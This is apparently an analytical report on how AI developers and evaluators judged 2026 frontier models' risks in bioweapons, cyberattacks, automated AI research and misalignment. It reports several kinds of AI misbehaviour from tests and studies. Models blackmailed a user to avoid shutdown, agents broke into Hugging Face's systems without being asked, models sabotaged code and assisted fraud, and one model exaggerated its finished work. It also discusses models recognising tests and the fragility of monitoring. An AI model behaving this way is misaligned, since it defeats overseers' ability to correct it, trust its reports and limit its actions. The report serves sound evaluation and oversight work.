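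The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived in August, more than halfway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that coding agents, which write and run programs from a general description of the goal, had made the computer side of biology more accessible than specialised scientific agents had in mid-2025. DNA assembly, where models did worst in the trial, depends partly on computer work, so later models may help more with it. But the trial is also a reason to be careful about inferring laboratory success from what a model can do on a computer.

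### The current verdict on known weapons

Anthropic still treats its strongest models as having reached the CB-1 threshold. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card states as a finding that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section is more cautious, saying that nobody can be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold and that Anthropic has, as a precaution, treated earlier models as passing it.

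Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has actually crossed the threshold. This makes sense for the company, since the answer would not change its safeguards. But the size of the uplift may then stay unknown, and a developer of a model without such safeguards would find that number very useful.

The estimated risk now depends mostly on the safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February and "low, but still not negligible" in September. The September rating assumes that the filters are running, but for eleven months they were not running on conversations by Anthropic's contractors.

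Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 that the model had not reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found the model's information accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make a significant difference to attackers with low or medium resources. Google DeepMind's threshold differs from CB-1, so the two companies could reach different verdicts even if they agreed about what the models can do.

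Evidence from real users is also beginning to appear. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, Anthropic published case studies of scientific researchers who had used its models to develop biological weapons. "Develop" can mean anything from asking about a design to producing a working weapon. Unlike laboratory trials, these cases are evidence that some people with scientific training will try to use models this way. They are poor evidence of how much the models helped, because nobody knows how far the researchers would have got without them.

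### New weapons

The threshold for new weapons has changed more than the one for known weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new weapons to better match the threat it was worried about. A model now meets that threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the project, from designing an agent to testing and using it.

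A model can help a team substantially without being able to replace its most important member. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The same finding might have put Mythos 5 over a threshold that required only substantial help.

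Mythos 5.1 was another close case. Some of the evidence suggests that it can replace much expertise. In one exercise, Frontier Design Group gave five teams, each with a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three included general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team's plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

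Mythos 5.1 also did well on an automated test of predicting how RNA sequences would behave and designing better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of them at design, on average, and nine-tenths at prediction. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic regards such skills as necessary for making new weapons but far from sufficient.

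Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold because of its weaknesses in collaborative work. It rarely produced ideas that the experts considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted a user's framing of a problem even when the framing was poor. It almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, and some figures it stated confidently turned out to be guesses. A team would need an expert to catch these mistakes, and the threshold concerns teams without one.

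This argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a few people's impressions. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but they had three complaints. The first was the size of the expert panel, which may have had fewer than ten members, with only three for chemistry.

The reviewers also thought that Anthropic might have underestimated the model on the RNA test. Each attempt was limited to two hours of computing tools and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would have cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours, and that much of a specialist's time costs several times more. Models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing, so the reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changed with it.

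The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological verdict, although it had given outsiders access to the model to examine other risks. Frontier Design Group and Dyno helped with the tests, but that is different from checking the conclusion Anthropic drew. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers recommended the same approach for major releases. The outside assessor would see all the private data behind the verdict, question the company, and publish a conclusion. Outside review matters more for CB-2 than for most verdicts because so much of the evidence consists of expert opinions that readers cannot check.

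Anthropic is itself less sure because the experts mostly used the version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, which it suspects had worse judgement than the released version. If so, the exercise made the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold look worse than they are.

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, got the same verdict. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a larger planning exercise, in which 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans from an earlier exercise using Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no plan in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas.

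Mowshowitz agreed that such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. But he wanted Anthropic to say what score would have, and doubted that its method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Without a score set beforehand, each new model can look like a small step from the last, and it is hard to say which step should have counted as crossing the threshold.

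Anthropic partly avoids this problem by adding safeguards before it declares a threshold crossed. It restricted access to some research biology on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged both to be below CB-2. The public version of Mythos 5.2, called Fable, has strong biological safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted version. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice more systematic. Developers would keep the existing thresholds as red lines but add warning levels between them, each linked to a bottleneck in weapons development that a model had made easier to get past.

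Those levels would be difficult to define. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous ability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in hacking, where experts had a clearer idea of the milestones and had watched models pass them for years.

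## How dangerous are current models in cyberattacks?

In tests, the strongest models have found unknown flaws in well-protected software and broken into a carefully secured company network without human help. The models' safeguards were off for the network test, and nobody was defending the network. AI-assisted attacks on real organisations rose in the autumn of 2026, but the attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

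Verdicts on cyberattacks have changed faster than those in any other area of risk. In December 2025, OpenAI judged one model below its lower cyber threshold, and on 1 September 2026 it declared another above its higher threshold.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems set up to resist attack) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

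When OpenAI gave its verdict on Astra, it restated the two ways a model can reach Critical. The first is to find flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working zero-day exploits without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. The second is to devise and carry out a new end-to-end strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

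Under OpenAI's framework, High abilities add to existing routes to severe harm, and Critical abilities may open new routes with no close precedent. The framework does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

### From below High to Critical in nine months

| Date | Model | Result or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges |
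| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld from general release by Anthropic |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical met |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical met |

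Britain's AI Security Institute saw a similar rise in performance on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and it also solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10.

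The institute had to revise its forecasts too. It measures the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would almost triple at the earlier rate and grow almost sixfold at the later one. Newer models then surpassed the institute's projections.

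The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a model could cross a cyber threshold even if its developer never set out to train it to hack.

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview can't be placed on OpenAI's scale because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In the model's April system card, Anthropic reported that it could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic limited access to a small number of partners for defensive work, and noted that its scaling policy did not require this restriction. The system card also concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", but that rating covered only weapons, misalignment and automated research. Five months later, OpenAI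 gave its highest cyber rating on the basis of similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* notes that Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos in June.

### The evidence that Astra met Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both automated tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had already retired its capture-the-flag test because models scored so high that it no longer distinguished between them.

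One of the replacements was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw and the patch that later fixed it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

This ability is useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install patches, and a published patch reveals where the flaw was. But ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find flaws itself, and OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different, already public one from memory.

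OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered and used two flaws that had not been public, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The new version made memory a much less likely explanation for Astra's success. But all 20 flaws were in the same engine, and each task began with a flaw that somebody else had found.

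The expert-led tests were closer to the threshold's wording. OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked the results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research.

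After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the released version's security features, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the operating system and went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

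These tests examined whether a model could both find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, in software that people use. But the detailed results cover only two products, and OpenAI chose both. It has withheld their names to protect systems that may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the targets were.

Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the hacking ability of AI models, had Astra look for flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

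Seven failures are weak evidence of inability. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time, assuming independent trials. Irregular's difficulty levels are also a poor guide to how often models succeed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so we can't easily tell how far the Elite challenges are beyond Astra's abilities.

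Irregular's finding does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's verdict. OpenAI counts the browser and operating system in its own tests as hardened, while Irregular may have a stricter standard for "fully hardened". A strict reader could still object that a handful of successes falls short of "many" critical systems. Against that, the verdict obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and delay parts of Astra's release, which gave the company a commercial reason to avoid the rating if it could. (Having the most powerful model also has some advertising value.)

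### The AI Security Institute's December test

Evidence from outside the industry came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The institute had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but Zero Energy had none. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

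| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median cost was $168, which is less than many security specialists earn in a day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to stay difficult for models for a lot longer.

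Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 100% would matter little to an attacker who could try twice. A bigger limitation is that all the runs took place on one network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not what proportion of other well-secured networks it could breach.

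The institute saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results also fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because finding flaws in a browser mostly bears on the first route to Critical, while working through an entire network is closer to the second.

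Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. One was that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do for someone who had stolen the weights or defeated the safeguards. Ordinary users have to get past them. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside OpenAI's test, the requests Astra didn't refuse would also have had to get past separate filters.

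Zero Energy also had no active defenders. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would have given a real security team time to notice the intruder and shut it out. Stealth may be a relative weakness of these models. In a set of smaller challenges from Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success both at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion.

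Finally, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the results may overstate how well the models would do from the planned starting point. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol had the same advantage.

### Attacks on real organisations

For most of 2026, attacks on real organisations did not rise as fast as the models' test scores. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented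 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to different measures, but some delay is likely because victims take time to discover and report a break-in. A month with few officially recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that attackers are not yet using a new ability.

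The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals originally used such programs to test defences. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) described how attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework was Artex. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and it was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

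According to the NCSC, these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They also generated a lot of conspicuous activity, which made the attacks easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

This is reassuring about the attacks of autumn 2026, but less so about the strongest models. Good practice that can stop an attacker with a cheap open model can still fail against one with an unrestricted copy of Astra. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and both Astra models got in anyway. The NCSC itself responded to that result with a blog post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

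How long that difference protects people depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. The institute later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. If they matched those jumps six months later, anyone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills from around March 2027.

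### Is a Critical capability a catastrophic risk?

Someone can accept that Astra is Critical and still doubt that it poses a catastrophic risk.

The argument that a Critical model poses a catastrophic risk is that many of the world's computers share the same software. A hospital, a port and a power company may all run the same operating system, so a single unknown flaw could let an attacker into all three. A Critical model can look for such flaws without a team of experts, and it can attack many targets at once. At the median cost in the December test, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

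Defenders can use the same models, and the record number of patches shows they are doing so. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in its kernel in one month. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and the NCSC does not think automated defences are mature enough to rely on yet. An attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails, but a company would be reluctant to let such a tool change a hospital's live network.

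A cyberattack may not need a human attacker. OpenAI requires protection against harmful actions that nobody asked for. During one of its tests that summer, AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The argument against catastrophic risk is that breaking into computers is only one step towards a catastrophe. To kill thousands of people, an attacker would have to use that access to cause physical damage that operators could not quickly stop or reverse. Neither OpenAI's published cyber tests of Astra nor the Zero Energy results measure whether a model could do this. Causing catastrophic economic harm is easier, but still difficult. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most destructive on record, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. That is ten times California's threshold for catastrophic damage, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition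 of severe harm.

Motive also limits the risk. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Criminals usually want victims who can pay, and states that could damage a rival's infrastructure have to consider retaliation. Motive is less of a limit if some people want to cause mass destruction and have so far lacked only the skill. Nobody knows how many such people exist, and we can't find out by testing models.

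OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That conclusion applies to the model with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. The danger from a stolen copy would depend much more on who had it and on how well their targets could limit the damage.

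## Can current models speed up AI research enough to be dangerous?

Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. The company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If automation doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic's models would cross its threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot easily check how close the models are to that threshold because Anthropic removed many of the measurements from the public version of its August report.

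### How faster research could lead to a catastrophe

In June 2026, Anthropic's research arm warned that using AI in AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its own successor with little human input. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that the research arm wanted the world to keep the option to slow or pause AI development.

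In a passage of its August risk report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes the most acute version of the threat as a year of progress equivalent to scaling up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

If AI research became many times faster, people would struggle to keep safeguards and assessments up to date. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, and GPT-5 came out before it ended. At that faster pace, several generations of models could appear during one such trial, each with abilities that nobody had tested.

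Rapid progress could also concentrate power. Anthropic's example is an authoritarian government whose lead in AI keeps growing until it has a decisive advantage in waging war and watching its citizens. The models doing the research could also develop dangerous goals, and people could then lose control of civilisation altogether. Mowshowitz thinks this account is too reassuring because automated research could cause unlimited harm even without dangerous goals or extreme speed.

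Anthropic wrote in February that the stakes of AI speeding up AI research could be several times those of any other threat it assesses, though its staff had not agreed on a probability. Yet it gave this threat the lowest rating of the four threats in that report. It called the risk "very low", without the "but not negligible" it added for sabotage and known weapons.

### How fast is too fast?

Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as making two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. A fixed past baseline is useful because if AI sped up research a little each year, comparing each year with the one before could hide a large change.

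Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026, and its later system cards follow the method it set out that month in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Models count as able to replace the company's researchers and engineers only if they cost no more than five times as much. Anthropic also interprets the policy as requiring that a doubling of the pace be sustained.

A model reaches OpenAI's High tier if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical tier is full automation of AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if models improved by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

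On pace alone, progress would have to be twice as fast to cross Anthropic's threshold and five times as fast to reach OpenAI's Critical tier. The thresholds differ partly because Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning rather than proof that the feedback loop has begun.

### The survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating the company's research. The task-based tests were no longer much help. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 below which Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

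Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought this was more likely than not.

The staff's reasons were that the model could not manage its own work on an ambiguous week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They said it had "raw power" but lacked taste, the judgement a researcher needs to choose which experiments are worth running. Even so, the median respondent thought the model doubled their productivity, and individual estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

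The question about entry-level researchers was reasonable because a model that cannot replace the most junior researcher cannot replace the entire staff. A confident "no" would have ruled out full automation by a wide margin, but the survey gave staff no way to give that answer.

### What METR objected to

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated this a significant issue and recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

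Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more doubtful on reflection. That may be true, since the question was easy to misread. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, so it considered this a minor issue.

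One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a "no". In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. METR dropped the criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues.

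METR was more worried about whether staff could judge such things at all. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in the same way, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring. But the survey asked them to forecast what a new model could do after three months of improvements, a harder task than judging their own past speed, and people who had barely used the model could easily have guessed too low.

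Further objections concern the argument itself, and better survey questions would not answer them. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields because it assumed AI research would be automated first. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in each field. Anthropic has since looked at other fields, though not in much depth. Its August estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

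The other objection is that research could speed up enormously before anyone automates all of it. Suppose people spend 10% of a project's time choosing its direction and the other 90% writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If models do that 90% ten times as fast, the project takes 19% of the original time (0.10 + 0.90/10), so it goes about five times as fast. The pace has far more than doubled, even though people still choose the direction and no model has replaced the whole staff.

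How realistic this is depends on what slows research down. If half of that 90% is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and models cannot shorten the wait, the project takes 59.5% of the original time (0.10 + 0.45 + 0.45/10). This makes it only 1.7 times as fast, below Anthropic's threshold. For the same reason, the share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of acceleration. If coding took up 30% of a project, doing all of it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast.

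METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The verdict was probably right, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic published that report.

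### Model 2 and the August report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk "low". It still put the company below the threshold, but with less confidence. The company's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements, and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

The report also described an unreleased model, Model 2, that staff were using heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous work. Anthropic considered it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

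Anthropic's new test, CoBench, measures whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's engineers have already solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from an earlier date, and another model marks its answer against the cause the engineers found. Mowshowitz treats CoBench as a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, but it covers only this narrower task. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

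This work is realistic and difficult, but it only involves diagnosing problems that somebody has already noticed and that have known answers. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so Model 2's lower score is evidence that it cannot. But a score of 90% would not show that it could, because researchers also have to decide what to study and recognise when a promising result is wrong.

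The percentages are also hard to interpret. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so Model 2 can probably diagnose more than 62.8% of the problems that come up in ordinary work. The omission should also have lowered Mythos Preview's score relative to other models' scores, but Mythos Preview still beat the newer Mythos 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations. A gap of a few points on CoBench is therefore weak evidence that one model speeds up research more than another.

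Keeping Model 2 inside Anthropic makes the verdict harder to check. METR could accept the February conclusion partly because thousands of outsiders had used Opus 4.6 and nobody had reported that it automated research. Model 2 will have no such record because only Anthropic's staff can use it, and theirs is the research it would accelerate.

### The system cards since July

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be below the threshold in July and reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September. The most important evidence for Mythos 5.1 was again the experience of Anthropic's staff, who had used the model extensively before release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished, and ignored important instructions. It also sometimes persisted with an approach that was plainly not working. These problems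 were milder than in some earlier models.

Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, and the margins of error overlap. All three are above the trend line from before April. Anthropic interprets this to mean that Mythos Preview shifted the line upwards once and that progress has since continued at its earlier rate.

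That fits the scores, but a few months of models are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the margins of error are several points wide. Anthropic also measures acceleration internally, and says those measures do not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. It admits that the measures lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change. That lag matters more for automated research than for most threats, because the danger is that the pace of research keeps increasing.

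METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It also drew on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic and an interview with a staff member. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on two tests that needed more judgement: an open-ended research report and an exercise in assessing conceptual arguments.

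METR tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up, because much of that research lacks the quick, clear feedback that the contest provides. METR was not checking whether the model met Anthropic's threshold.

### How much does research judgement matter?

Many of these verdicts depend on the claim that models lack research judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Claude cannot yet replace Anthropic's whole research staff, but he considers that a high bar and thinks it is more useful to ask how far the models have progressed towards it. Claude already does tasks that used to take a large share of engineers' time, and its reported failings seem to him no worse than a junior employee's.

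Better judgement would help most where computing power is scarce. In the earlier example, waiting for chips limited the project to 1.7 times its normal speed. If a model chose experiments so well that the project needed only half as many, the waiting time would halve and the project would run at 2.7 times its normal speed (1/(0.10 + 0.45/2 + 0.45/10) ≈ 2.7). That would be more than a doubling, even with people still setting the direction.

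The pace could also double without models gaining better judgement, because a model can do the engineering while people supply the ideas. Checking the results might then become the bottleneck. Mythos 5.1 exaggerated how much it had finished and often failed to verify important claims. As long as models do this, researchers have to spend some of the time they save checking which results are real. A company in a hurry could speed up its research without a better model by skipping some of that checking.

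## Could a current model cause a catastrophe by its own actions?

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it has become less sure. It rated the risk from its own models "very low" in October 2025 and "low" in August 2026. Both ratings depend heavily on the claim that Claude models cannot hide their actions well enough to get away with serious misbehaviour.

If a current model caused a catastrophe, it would probably do so indirectly, by making its successors more dangerous. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe as an example of a very large effect. If that likelihood were 2%, the model would have to raise it to at least 3%, a change nobody could observe directly.

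This threat is harder to assess than the others because it depends on what a model would choose to do as well as what it can do. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should consider both what a criminal could ask a very capable model to do and what the model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. Tests are better at measuring ability than at predicting this behaviour. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may have done so because it recognised them as tests.

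*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, lists further difficulties. Some behaviour appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions, so short tests miss it. Researchers also rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which may be a fragile source of evidence.

Nobody disputes that current models sometimes misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in simulated settings in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In experiments they reported a year earlier, models from across the industry did things such as blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. People disagree about whether a model could misbehave badly enough, and for long enough before anyone stopped it, to contribute to a catastrophe.

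### From the pilot to Mythos Preview

Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report as practice for a document that Anthropic's policy would require once its models became more capable. They knew of no other developer that had published a complete argument of this kind. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They did not find this reassuring enough on its own, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one.

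Anthropic called the document a risk report because it was meant to estimate how much risk existed. A safety case would have implied that the risk was below some level set in advance. Writing the report led the company to substantially revise its threat models and adjust its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The report (Anthropic, 2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, so its assessment was two months old when it was published.

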